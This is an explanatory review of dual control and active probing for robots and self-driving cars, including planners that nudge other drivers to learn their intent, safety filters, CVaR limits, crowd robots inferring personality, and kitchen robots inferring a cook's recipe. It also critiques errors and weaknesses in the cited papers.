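The robot uses the same steering wheel to drift and to merge, so it can't cleanly separate learning from acting. Control theorists have studied this problem since A. A. Feldbaum published *Dual control theory* in 1960. In dual control, the controller chooses each action both for its direct effect and for what it will reveal.

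Hu and Fisac take their formal definition of dual effect from this tradition, including a 1974 paper by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse. A control has a dual effect if it has a nonzero probability of changing the variance or a higher central moment of a hidden state. The definition excludes the mean because a control can shift it without making anyone more or less certain. For a hidden state that falls into categories, such as yielder and non-yielder, the definition uses entropy instead.

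Steering has a dual effect in the yielding example because drifting leaves 0.72 bit of uncertainty on average, while driving on leaves about 0.99. It would have no dual effect if both types of driver reacted identically to every movement. But a dual effect does not guarantee sensible probing, since a car that swerves at random also changes how much it learns about other drivers.

To probe sensibly, the robot has to plan over the physical state x and its belief b together. The Bellman recursion, the standard equation for planning backwards from the end of a task, then reads

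V_k(x, b) = min_u { ℓ(x, u) + E[ V_{k+1}(x′, b′) ] }

V_k is the lowest expected cost from step k onward, u is the robot's action, and ℓ is the cost of that step. The next state x′ and the next belief b′ both depend on how the person responds, so the robot averages over the possible responses. At the last step, V is the cost of the final state.

Like an exact POMDP solution, the recursion values information only for the better decisions it makes possible. Planning over several steps can reveal value that a single step misses. Return to the case where waiting costs 1 unit, and let each drift cost 0.05. One drift can't change the decision, so a robot that looks one drift ahead keeps still. With two drifts available, the calculation runs backwards:

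- After one slow response, the belief is 0.8. A second drift produces another slow response with probability 0.68, which raises the belief to 0.94 and makes merging worthwhile. The expected cost from here is 0.77, including the second drift, compared with 1 for waiting.
- If the driver kept speed after the first drift, the belief is 0.2. Even a slow response to a second drift would bring it back only to 0.5, so the robot waits and pays 1.
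- Before any drift, the expected cost of starting is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.94. This is less than 1, so the robot should drift.

The example is easy to solve because it has only two driver types and two responses, and a single number describes the belief. On a road, the number of histories and beliefs in the recursion grows exponentially, as in any other POMDP. Hu and Fisac call the recursion intractable in all but the simplest cases, so practical planners approximate it.

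### Adding an information term or approximating the recursion

Explicit methods, such as the planner of Sadigh and colleagues, replace the long recursion with an added reward for learning. Implicit methods have no such reward and instead simplify the recursion, for example by considering only a few possible responses and a few steps of learning.

Explicit methods are easier to set up and usually easier to solve, but the right weight on information changes with the situation. In the table above, the drift gains 0.28 bit in every row, but each bit saves nothing when the penalty for waiting is 1, about 1.8 units when it is 3, and about 5.4 when it is 5. A planner with one fixed weight will therefore probe too often in some traffic and too little elsewhere.

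The information term may also be a rough stand-in for information. In a simulated one-lane merge, Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, used an explicit planner that adds this term to the cost it minimizes:

C · b(cautious) · b(aggressive) · (distance² − reaction distance²)

The product of the two probabilities is largest when the car is least sure, so uncertainty makes the car approach the other driver. In their driver model, however, a driver starts to react at a fixed distance, and the cautious and aggressive reactions differ by the same amount at every distance inside it. Once the car is within that distance, it learns nothing more about the driver by moving closer, but the term still rewards it for doing so. An implicit planner with the same driver model would have no reason to move any closer just to learn.

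### Hu and Fisac's scenario tree

Hu and Fisac built an implicit planner for a car trying to overtake a human driver. The planner models the driver's action as a blend of what a focused driver and a distracted driver would do, and it estimates both the weights of the blend and whether the driver prefers the left or right lane. Only a focused driver makes room for a car that is trying to merge. Each part of the blend has its own noisily rational model, which the planner replaces with a bell curve centred on the best action so that it can update its belief with a short formula.

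The planner replaces the full range of possible futures with a scenario tree. The root is the present situation and belief. Each branch leads to the situation and belief that would result from one sampled combination of hidden state and random disturbance. At each node, the car must choose one action before it knows which branch it will follow. Once the person's response has separated the branches, the car can act differently on each. The planner chooses all of these actions together to minimize the probability-weighted average cost over the tree.

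If an early movement makes a focused driver and a distracted driver respond differently, the planner becomes more certain which driver it faces in each branch of its scenario tree, and its later actions fit that driver better. The planner can discover such a probe only if the tree changes with the plan. Hu and Fisac therefore draw random samples in advance from a standard bell curve, and the planner shifts and stretches them to match the belief that each candidate plan would produce. Earlier scenario trees for robots near people used fixed samples, so a plan could not alter what the robot expected to learn.

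The tree grows quickly as it branches, so it branches only at first. In Hu and Fisac's illustrated example, it branches for two steps and then continues for four without branching. During the branching stage, the planner updates its belief after each predicted response from the driver. After that, each scenario continues as a single line, and the planner models no further learning about the driver. The car can still use what it learned earlier because each line has its own plan.

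This cut-off limits which probes the planner can find. At 0.2 seconds per step, the two branching steps cover 0.4 seconds and the whole tree covers 1.2 seconds. Unlike the simulated drivers, real drivers often need around a second to notice a drifting car and brake, so their response could come after the 0.4 seconds in which the planner accounts for learning.

### Checking the belief update

For the blend weights, the belief is a bell curve with covariance Σ, which in one dimension is simply the variance. Let F describe how strongly the hidden weights show up in the driver's motion, given the robot's action, and let R be the covariance of the random scatter in that motion. Hu and Fisac print the updated covariance as

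Σ′ = Σ + (Fᵀ R⁻¹ F)⁻¹

This can't be right, because it makes the robot less certain after every observation. Under the standard rule for bell curves, it is the precisions (the inverses of the covariances) that add:

Σ′ = (Σ⁻¹ + Fᵀ R⁻¹ F)⁻¹

Suppose the driver slows by w metres per second for each metre of drift, the robot's belief about w has a variance of 4, and the driver's speed scatters with a variance of 1. After a half-metre drift, the precision of the belief rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so its variance falls from 4 to 2, but the printed formula gives a variance of 8. With no drift, the robot learns nothing about w, so the variance should stay at 4, but the printed formula makes it infinite.

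The mistake does not undermine the paper's theorem that the planner's actions have a dual effect. The proof requires only that the robot's action influence the updated covariance, which it does in both formulas. The error was probably only in the written paper, since the simulated robot did become more certain about people as it watched them. The extended version, *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023), gives the correct rule.

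### How the planner performed in simulation

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others. One was an explicit dual planner that used the information-gain term from Sadigh and colleagues with a carefully tuned weight. Another used a scenario tree but did not account for learning from the driver's responses within its plan. A third treated its best guess about the driver as certain. The last modeled driving as a game and matched its strategy to the one it inferred the human was playing. All five inferred the driver's hidden state by the same method while driving but used the result differently in planning.

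The team tested several designs of each planner, some more cautious than others, and ran each design 100 times with different starting positions, hidden states and disturbances. The implicit planner best combined a low collision rate with a low driving cost. Its collision rate stayed below 15% even in its least cautious design. The explicit planner also kept collisions low but always had a higher driving cost.

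A collision rate near 15% would be unacceptable on a road. It arose partly because these planners treated collision avoidance as a heavy penalty rather than an absolute rule, so the figures are useful for ranking the planners but are little help in judging whether any of them is safe.

Individual runs illustrate the effect of probing. In one, the implicit planner approached the human's car along the middle of the road, which helped it learn the driver's preferred lane and left it room to swerve when that preference changed. The three planners without dual control collided in the same scenario. In another run, the implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds, while the game-based planner was still stuck after 10 seconds behind a driver who would have made room.

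Computing time was a serious weakness. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, so a planner running live has to finish within that time.

| Planner | Seconds per step, one person | Seconds per step, three people |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual | 0.478 | 4.03 |
| Explicit dual | 0.481 | 4.17 |
| Scenario tree that expects no learning | 0.184 | 1.37 |
| Best guess taken as true | 0.333 | 0.775 |
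| Game-based | 1.92 | 19.3 |

The implicit planner was too slow by a factor of more than two with one person and about twenty with three. The explicit planner was no faster in this comparison because it used the same kind of tree. The tree grows mostly because it branches on every combination of the people's preferences and samples. If each person had two possible lane preferences and the planner drew two samples for each preference, the tree would have 16 branches after two steps with one person and 4,096 with three.

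### Simulated people who fit the planner's model

A more basic objection is that Hu and Fisac generated the simulated drivers' behaviour with the same game-solving method that the planner used to predict how drivers value their actions. The simulated drivers therefore tended to react to a probe as the planner predicted. This helps any planner that predicts reactions, but it helps a probing planner most, because its early movements are useful only if it interprets the reactions correctly.

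Hu and colleagues answered part of this objection in the extended version. They simulated the other driver with a separate simulator whose settings the planner could not see, and tried to make the driver behave in ways the planner's model did not include. Over 50 runs per design, the implicit planner again did better than the explicit planner and the planners without dual control. They acknowledge that even these simulated drivers might differ from real people.

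They also replayed 50 recordings of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with a safety filter preventing collisions for every planner. The average driving cost was 1.35 for the implicit planner, 1.57 for the explicit one, and between 1.81 and 1.89 for the three without dual control. The implicit planner's advantage over the scenario tree that expected no learning was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the explicit planner was not (p = 0.123).

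A recorded driver can't respond to a car that wasn't there during the recording. The planner can still draw a conclusion from a probe, because a driver who ignores a drift looks distracted. But every driver in a replay ignores the drift, including those who would have made room in reality. Recordings therefore provide realistic human motion but don't test the human responses that a probe relies on.

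The comparisons also don't show how much of the benefit comes from probing. The implicit planner accounted for future learning and could act to learn more, whereas the rival tree planner did not account for any learning during its plan, even from watching. A car can plan better just by accounting for the information it expects to have in a second, for instance by keeping both lanes available until then. To isolate the value of probing, researchers would need a planner that accounts for future learning but treats the amount as unaffected by its actions.

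Hu and colleagues then tested the planner on one-tenth-scale cars at a test track, running it and each comparison planner five times. Both cars were robots, and the other car gave way with some probability once the planner's car came close. In a representative run, the dual planner overtook about as cleanly as a planner that received the other car's plans directly, while a version that learned only passively never got past. Every planner finished each planning cycle in under 0.1 seconds, so dual control can run live with one other car. The team leaves tests with human participants to future work.

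### Planners since 2025

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation dual control needs and to use it in busier traffic. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, Qi and colleagues observe that cars interact strongly only now and then, and they rank five kinds of planner by how much interaction each takes into account. The simplest plans for the worst the other driver could do. The second considers several possible futures but assumes the other driver won't react, and the third includes reactions. The last two, the explicit and implicit dual planners, also account for what the car could learn from those reactions.

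Qi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose among planners as the situation changes, so that the car uses a basic planner most of the time and the most advanced one in rare but critical moments. The value of information gives a good reason to do this, because when no human response could change what the car does next, a dual planner uses a lot of computing time to reach the same decision as a simple one.

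*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extended the implicit approach to multi-lane roads with several reacting cars. Besides exact movements, the planner must choose lanes and whether to pass ahead of each car, behind it or to one side. These lane and passing decisions involve yes-or-no choices that multiply quickly, so a neural network predicts them. The planner fixes the high-confidence predictions and uses a conventional search to settle the rest. Fixing 76.3% of the choices this way made the planner 2.5 times faster on average, with almost no loss in plan quality.

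Their example is a roundabout. The automated car overtakes on the inner lane and then must return to the outer lane to exit, but another car is in the way. The automated car edges over to see how the other driver reacts. If the driver yields, it exits; otherwise, it drives another lap. The extra lap is a penalty like the one for waiting in the yielding example, and here it is high enough to make the probe worthwhile.

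Other groups have changed the method of calculation. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies dual control to joining a motorway from a ramp and aims to avoid strong assumptions about how people drive. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) combines probing with deliberate attempts to influence the other driver at merges and at junctions without signals.

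The planner of Zhu and colleagues uses a very simple model of drivers. Each driver is either cautious or aggressive, stays in lane, and reacts to the automated car but not to the other drivers. When the automated car is about to merge, cautious drivers always aim for a speed slightly below its own and aggressive drivers for one slightly above. Because these types are so distinct, a short probe usually reveals which type a driver is, so a planner that relies on this model will tend to overestimate the value of probing a real driver who is harder to read.

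## Keeping probes safe, and probing several people at once

A probe is informative only when the robot can't already predict the response. That uncertainty also makes the probe risky. In the yielding-driver example, half of all first drifts leave the car closer to a driver who has not made room.

*Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* points out that a robot can stay safe only with respect to its own model of the person. A robot probes because that model is incomplete, so it has to judge the danger of a probe using the same incomplete model. The three main safeguards are overriding dangerous actions, limiting the probability of a collision, and limiting the average of the worst outcomes.

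### Overriding a dangerous plan

A safety filter, or shield, checks each planned action just before the robot carries it out. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) describes the general form, which needs a safe set of situations and a fallback policy that can keep the robot inside that set whatever the person does. If the planned action, combined with some action open to the person, could take the pair outside the safe set, the filter substitutes the fallback, typically an emergency manoeuvre. Otherwise the robot carries out its plan unchanged. In the paper's highway example, the situations to avoid include any in which the cars are within 5.5 metres of each other lengthwise and 2 metres sideways.

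A robot that starts inside the safe set stays there whatever the human does within assumed physical limits, including actions that have almost no probability under the robot's belief. The guarantee therefore does not rely on that belief, but it does require accurate sensing, a correct model of how the vehicles move, and limits wide enough to cover what people do.

Emergency manoeuvres are uncomfortable and slow the robot down, and a planner that ignores the filter triggers them more often than necessary. SHARP predicts when the filter would step in and plans around those situations. Its designers tested it on recorded human trajectories from the Waymo dataset, 50 in an overtaking task and 50 at an intersection, and in 50 simulations with a computer-driven car that reacted. SHARP improved performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that had the same filter and a penalty for coming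 close, but did not predict when the filter would step in.

SHARP does not probe because, to keep the computation manageable, it assumes that people don't react to the robot. P(r | a, h) is therefore the same for every action a, and no action is more informative than another. Hu and colleagues later combined a filter with implicit dual control, which does probe. With a filter, the car can continue a nudge only while it could still escape the worst possible response.

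### Limiting probabilities and worst outcomes

A chance constraint accepts a plan only if the predicted probability of a collision stays below a chosen limit, such as 1%. It leaves the robot more freedom than a filter does because the robot can ignore very unlikely behaviour. But the risk accumulates over repeated probes, so a car that took a 1% risk on each of 100 independent probes would have a 63% chance of at least one collision.

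The limit also applies only to the probability the robot predicts. Suppose a rule allows up to a 10% chance of merging beside a driver who won't yield. The robot that overestimated β in the earlier example would merge, because it estimates that chance at 6% when it is really 20%.

A chance constraint doesn't account for how bad a collision would be. Suppose two probes each have a 2% chance of contact, but contact would be a scrape with a loss of 1 unit for the first probe and a serious crash with a loss of 50 units for the second. A chance constraint would allow both or reject both. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Here the worst 5% consists of the 2% with contact and another 3% without, so the CVaR is 0.4 units for the first probe and 20 for the second.

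Planners can also apply CVaR to a safety margin, such as the distance left before a collision. If the predicted margin follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the lowest share α is

CVaR = μ − σ · φ(z) / α

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α below it, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. For the worst 5%, this comes to μ − 2.06σ. A margin with a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres has a 2.3% chance of falling below zero, so it passes a 5% chance constraint. Its CVaR is −0.09 metres, so a rule requiring a positive CVaR rejects it. Any plan with a positive CVaR at this level also has a collision probability below 5%. Like the chance constraint, though, CVaR is only as reliable as the predictions behind it.

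### Probing for the largest change in belief

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, used none of these safeguards. Their car avoids danger through a safety reward with a hand-chosen weight, much as the planner of Sadigh and colleagues does. They changed what the car tries to learn. It maximizes the information radius, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, between its present belief b and its predicted belief b′ after the probe:

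D(b, b′) = ½ Σₕ b(h) · log₂[b(h) / m(h)] + ½ Σₕ b′(h) · log₂[b′(h) / m(h)]

Here m is the average of the two beliefs. The information radius is zero if the belief stays the same and grows with any change, even one that leaves the car less certain. Suppose a driver ignores a drift, and the car's belief that the driver is a yielder falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Entropy rises by 0.28 bit, which is a loss under an entropy objective but a gain of 0.07 bit under the information radius. A car that maximizes the information radius therefore has more reason to test a belief that may be wrong.

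In simulation, the car alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing. In one scenario, it drove at 20 metres per second ahead of a driver who wanted to travel at 25. After 50 seconds, a passive car estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second, because the driver could go no faster than the car in front. The probing car estimated 23.56. The probing car then slowed to get the driver to move into the faster lane, and the driver's speed rose by 20%.

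In the other scenario, a lane was ending and the car had to learn how large a gap the driver behind needed, so that it could open one in the next lane. After 70 seconds, the passive estimate was 108.62 metres and the probing estimate was 48.27 metres. Wang and colleagues compare these with an average of 42.18 metres on a real highway. A more direct standard is the gap the simulated driver was set to want at that speed, which was 32 metres. The probing estimate was about half again as large as that, and the passive estimate was more than three times as large. With the better estimate, the probing car accelerated and braked 40% less, and the surrounding traffic did so 38% less. The drivers were all simulated and followed a standard car-following formula.

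### Probing less when the risk is high

*Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* adds an explicit cut-off. A predictor supplies three possible paths for each nearby car, with a probability for each. The planner maximizes a weighted sum of progress, safety and the expected change in its belief about each driver, with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. It gives no credit for learning from a predicted path whose risk exceeds a threshold, where

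risk = p · (1 + exp(−α · W))

Here p is the path's probability, W is a distance between the robot's planned position and the other car's predicted position, allowing for uncertainty in both, and α sets how fast risk falls with distance. Since neither p nor the exponential can exceed 1, the risk cannot exceed 2. But the paper lists a threshold of 5, which the risk could never reach, so it would never stop a probe. If that figure is right, the safety in the results came from the ordinary penalty for getting too close.

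The tests used simulated traffic, with three other cars in the lane change and seven at the intersection. The baselines were a chance-constrained planner and a version of the same planner without probing.

| Planner | Lane changes completed | Time to merge (s) | Intersections crossed safely | Intersection collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained | 62% | 9.27 | 89% | 3% |
| No probing | 82% | 7.22 | 93% | 0.5% |
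| Probing | 98% | 6.87 | 96% | 0% |

Probing raised the success rate by 16 percentage points in the lane change but only 3 at the intersection. The cars at the intersection used controllers that did not match the planner's model of drivers, which may explain part of the difference. According to the paper, the version without probing gives zero weight to the term that represents safety elsewhere in the paper. This is probably a misprint, but if it is accurate, the comparison does not test probing.

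The result of a successful probe can quickly become outdated. In one trial, a simulated driver switched from defensive to aggressive after seven seconds, and the planner took another 0.7 seconds to detect the change. By then the planner's car had merged. When the driver switched after two seconds instead, the car got only partway into the lane.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* instead limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes. Within that limit, the planner tries to reduce the entropy of its belief about another driver and steer the encounter toward cooperative behaviour. The belief covers the driver's intent (aggressive, neutral or cooperative) and the different ways of carrying it out, such as braking gradually or suddenly.

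The paper describes this as probing when ambiguity could compromise safety, but its algorithm doesn't check for that condition. It includes the information term at every step, and probing fades only because little entropy is left to remove once the belief has settled. The printed objective also has the wrong sign, so minimizing it would increase uncertainty. This mistake is probably only in the text, since the beliefs became more certain in the example run.

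In 500 simulated runs per planner, the steering planner completed 96% of lane merges and 94% of intersection crossings. The success rates were 92% and 88% for the 2025 probing planner, 87% and 84% for the chance-constrained planner, and 82% and 78% for the planner of Wang and colleagues. The steering planner merged in 2.03 seconds on average, compared with 4.72 seconds for the next fastest planner, but it also left the smallest gaps. In dense, fast traffic it sometimes misread aggressive drivers and crashed. The simulated drivers reacted deterministically to its probes, as real drivers would not. The chance-constrained planner succeeded in 62% of lane changes in the earlier paper's test and 87% in this one, so success rates from different papers are not comparable.

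Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, made the CVaR limit depend on how much the car knows. If v is the variance of the belief about the driver's style, the safety margin must satisfy

CVaR of the margin ≥ h + κ · v

where h is a basic margin and κ sets how much extra room uncertainty requires. A car that knows little about the driver has to probe from further away, and may come closer as it learns. The reward for learning shrinks along with v, so the car stops probing without a separate rule. Wang and colleagues prove that the information term can raise the planned cost of everything else by at most its weight times v / (1 + v), plus any solver error. But the planner can break the CVaR limit by accepting a penalty, so the limit does not guarantee safety.

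They also removed parts of the planner to see what each contributed, in simulated merges and crossings with one other driver.

| Version | Successful runs | Collisions | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess taken as true | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 |

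The fixed margin produced the fewest collisions but the longest times. Probing saved time, and adding the adaptive margin cut the probing car's collisions by more than half.

In a separate comparison of 500 merges per planner, the full planner collided in 1.2% of runs, against 3.0% for a version of the planner of Sadigh and colleagues. The next-best planner, which also learns about drivers through its own actions, collided in 1.4%, but the difference of one collision (seven against six) is too small to rank the two. The full planner's solver averaged 0.32 seconds on merges and 0.65 seconds at intersections, longer than the simulation's 0.1-second time step. Wang and colleagues leave real-time control to future work.

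### Moving a robot through a crowd

A robot in a crowd may be able to draw informative responses from several people with a single movement, rather than probing them one at a time. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a planner for this in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*. The hidden state is each person's personality, described by three traits from the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. Earlier work had linked these traits to how people walk through crowds, such as how readily they dodge others.

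The team trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians to predict how someone with a given personality would move. For each person, the robot keeps a separate set of probabilities over a fixed set of representative personalities. It then samples its own possible paths, predicts how everyone nearby would respond, and adds up the information gain across all of them. It balances this total against avoiding collisions and exploring the room. To save time, it predicts each person's movement from their average estimated personality instead of making a prediction for every candidate personality. Planning a step took 0.075 seconds with one person and 0.463 seconds with thirty.

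The sum leads the robot toward people it knows little about, since someone whose personality it has already settled offers almost no further gain. Ji and colleagues compared it with a robot that had the same planner but no information term, in two simulated rooms with 1 to 100 people. On average, probing lowered the prediction error by 29.2% and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%. These are the results for the ring-shaped room:

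| People | Error, passive | Error, probing | Entropy left, passive | Entropy left, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 1.67 | 4.08 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.20 | 2.93 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 1.88 | 3.19 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 0.59 |

Probing helped least in the largest crowd, where people constantly get in one another's way and a passive robot sees plenty of reactions. With that crowd, probing improved accuracy by 13% in this room and 6% in the other.

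The probing robot's uncertainty fell much further than its error, which suggests that it became overconfident. With five people, it was almost certain of its estimates, yet its error was slightly larger than that of the passive robot among 100 people, which remained far less certain. A safeguard that relaxes as the robot grows more certain, like the adaptive CVaR margin, would be risky when the robot is overconfident.

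The probing robot also came close to people much more often, with 2,029 close encounters to the passive robot's 82 when one person was in the ring. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing informative movements, because a robot that just followed people around would also have seen more reactions. Neither robot collided with anyone in a 20,000-step run with thirty people, but the planner relies on a distance penalty and a learned avoidance network, neither of which has been proven to prevent collisions.

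### Studies with adults and autistic participants

Ji and colleagues then recruited 20 adults aged 22 to 31, who filled in a personality questionnaire and steered a dot through a simulated crowd for 160 seconds. One of the other dots was the probing robot, which the team had made less forward than in the simulations. Its personality estimates correlated moderately with the questionnaire results (0.47). When the team reduced personality to two classes, aggressive or shy, the robot classified 14 of the 20 people correctly, compared with the 11 it would have got right by calling everyone aggressive. The study had no passive robot for comparison, so it doesn't show whether probing helped. Four of the 20 people said that some dot in the game had behaved unacceptably.

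The same adults later watched videos of simulated crowds and judged whether highlighted figures were aggressive or shy. They were right 81.5% of the time when the crowd contained a probing robot and 63.9% when it contained a passive one. The difference was largest in crowds of five and not significant in crowds of ten or thirty. This suggests that probing draws out revealing behaviour in sparse crowds, but the adults only watched, and the probed figures were simulated.

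An exploratory study used a similar computer game with seven autistic participants, aged 9 to 20, and eight neurotypical ones, aged 10 to 16. Each played six sessions over three days. To keep the game comfortable, the team made the robot probe less the longer it spent near the player, and return gradually to probing after it moved away. The robot's personality estimates were more extreme and more consistent across sessions for the autistic group. Ji and colleagues attribute this to repetitive behaviour. Some autistic players, for example, always headed straight for the target, while others always avoided the other dots.

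The study is far from a diagnostic test, even setting aside whether a robot should infer autism from how someone moves. The groups also differed in sex, practice time and intelligence scores. Six of the seven autistic participants were male, while six of the eight neurotypical participants were female. The autistic participants had at least 30 minutes of practice, and the neurotypical participants had at most five. Intelligence scores ranged from 60 to 90 among the autistic participants who had one, while all but one of the neurotypical participants scored 105 or more. The remaining neurotypical participant scored 85, and the robot's estimates for that person were as extreme as those for the autistic group. Every participant interacted with the probing robot, so the study can't show whether a passive robot would have found the same differences.

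## Steering a shared task to the choice that reveals a person's goal

A nudge can show a driver's style within a second or two, but a goal can stay hidden for much longer because people with different goals often begin in the same way. Someone who fills a pan with water and adds salt may be making oatmeal or a vegetable stew, and the robot learns little about which by watching these steps.

*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) measures this difficulty by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take before revealing their goal. For a pair of goals, *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it as the length of the longest opening sequence of steps shared by plans for both. Designers can reduce it by changing the environment in advance so that the plans diverge sooner.

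A robot that shares the task can also get the person to reveal their goal sooner by taking some of the common steps itself. Suppose two recipes have four steps in common, and the cook leaves the distinguishing step until last. Working alone, the cook takes four steps before revealing the recipe, but only two if a robot takes every other common step.

### Finding the point where goals part

In 2024, Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues proposed in *Planning with Critical Decision Points* that a robot should steer people toward "critical decision points", states in which different goals would lead to different next actions. They tried the idea in a game of hide-and-seek, and Ghose and colleagues extended it to shared cooking in 2026.

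The robot needs a policy bank, which holds several plausible ways of pursuing each goal. A policy gives the probability of each next action a in a state s after a history H. Averaging the policies for goal i gives π̄ᵢ(a | s, H), the robot's prediction for a person with that goal. The total disagreement between goals is then

M(s, H) = Σ_{i<j} D(π̄ᵢ(· | s, H), π̄ⱼ(· | s, H))

where the sum covers every pair of goals and D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. Two ways of making the same omelette do not add to M just by differing from each other, because M compares goals.

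D can be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two predictions give each action. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

Suppose a person is making either a parfait or oatmeal, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. Both recipes still need a spoon and oats. The parfait also needs sugar, and the oatmeal needs salt. The robot moves first, and then the person fetches a randomly chosen item that their recipe still needs.

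| Robot's move | Chance that the move is useful | Chance that the person's next move settles the question | Disagreement M | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | – | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fetches the spoon | 100% | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fetches the sugar | 50% | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Fetching the spoon helps with either dish and leaves the person fewer moves that don't reveal which one they're making. If the robot could fetch the oats too, only the sugar or the salt would remain, and the person's next move would give the robot a full bit of information. The central idea of the cooking study is that by doing only what serves every recipe, the robot uses up the uninformative moves and leaves the person to make the revealing one. Unlike a driver who meets a nudging car, the person doesn't have to react to the robot and can just keep cooking.

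Unlike information gain, M does not depend on the robot's belief. If the robot were already 95% sure of the parfait, fetching the spoon would still produce a disagreement of 0.50, but the information gain would be only 0.14 bit. With 30 recipes, M is a sum over 435 pairs, and a pair that the robot has practically ruled out can count as much as the two recipes it is undecided between.

### Planning the robot's next step in the kitchen

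In the cooking study, the robot has a list of 30 recipes, all variants of oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie or stew. It isn't told which one the person is making. The two take turns, and the person moves first.

The steps of a recipe can come in so many valid orders that the robot can't look them all up. Ghose and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders for each recipe and trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each recipe from a sequence of actions. The network picked the right recipe for 83.86% of the held-out test sequences.

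Before each move, the robot builds a look-ahead tree in which its own possible actions alternate with the person's. The tree is four actions deep and normally follows only the five likeliest actions at each point, so it has at most 625 endpoints. The robot scores every endpoint, takes the first step toward the one with the lowest cost, and watches what the person does. It then updates its belief and builds a new tree. The cost is

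C = λ₁ · G(F) + λ₂ · dissimilarity(bel(H), bel(F))

Here F is the imagined sequence of future actions, H is what the person has done so far, and bel gives the recipe probabilities that a sequence suggests. G is the generality score, an estimate of how often the policies in the whole bank would produce F. Collecting water fits many recipes, while pouring a particular ingredient into a particular container commits the robot to a few. The team chose λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10 by experiment.

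The robot minimizes this cost, so the sign of each term matters, and the paper leaves the signs unclear. As printed, the formula penalizes general actions, the opposite of what the team intended, so G presumably enters with its sign reversed. The dissimilarity term is harder to interpret. Ghose and colleagues first say it favours actions that change the robot's belief as much as possible, which would also require a reversed sign. Later they say it keeps the robot to actions relevant to the person's goal, which minimizing dissimilarity as printed would do.

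Choosing the single best endpoint is also risky, because it treats the person's moves as if the robot could pick them. In the parfait example, fetching either the spoon or the sugar could lead to a response that fully reveals the person's goal, so the two moves look equally informative when judged by their best endpoints. The robot has to average over the person's possible responses to determine that the spoon is much better, although a preference for general actions would also lead it to choose the spoon.

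### Results for 30 simulated recipes

Ghose and colleagues ran every recipe three times with a simulated person who always took a valid next step. The recipes needed 18.7 steps on average, and the team counted how many extra steps each pair took.

| Robot's method | Extra steps | Approximate share of the robot's moves wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history and generality | 0.70 | 7% |
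| Information-gain maximization | 7.02 | 55% |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

The last column can be calculated from the averages if the robot made half of all the moves, including every wasted one. The full method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than the other three. The last wrong guess is the better measure, since any robot may guess the right recipe early by luck.

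To see what each of the two cost terms contributes, the team tested them separately in an ablation study. With generality alone, the robot predicted the recipe well but took many unnecessary steps, because it kept avoiding specific actions. With dissimilarity alone, it took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted poorly. These results would make sense if the general actions make the person reveal the recipe, and the dissimilarity term mainly keeps the robot's actions in line with its current belief rather than gathering information.

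Another ablation removed the history, so the robot judged each state in isolation and combined actions that don't occur together in any recipe, such as fetching a glass and a mixing spoon. Extra steps rose from 0.70 to 9.46, but the missing history may not be the only cause. As Ghose and colleagues describe it, this version also chose whichever move it expected to yield the most immediate information, so it may have lacked the preference for general actions too.

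### Whether the rival methods had a fair test

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced Bayesian Delegation for a different problem. Their simulated cooks all know the recipe and move at the same time without communicating. Each must infer which part of the job the others are doing, then decide whether to join in or do something else. Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs using the method finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 37.6 for pairs that started with the same beliefs but never updated them, and 71.1 for pairs in which each cook did whatever it could finish fastest. The method's inferences were also closer than those of four alternatives to the inferences of 45 people who watched such scenes.

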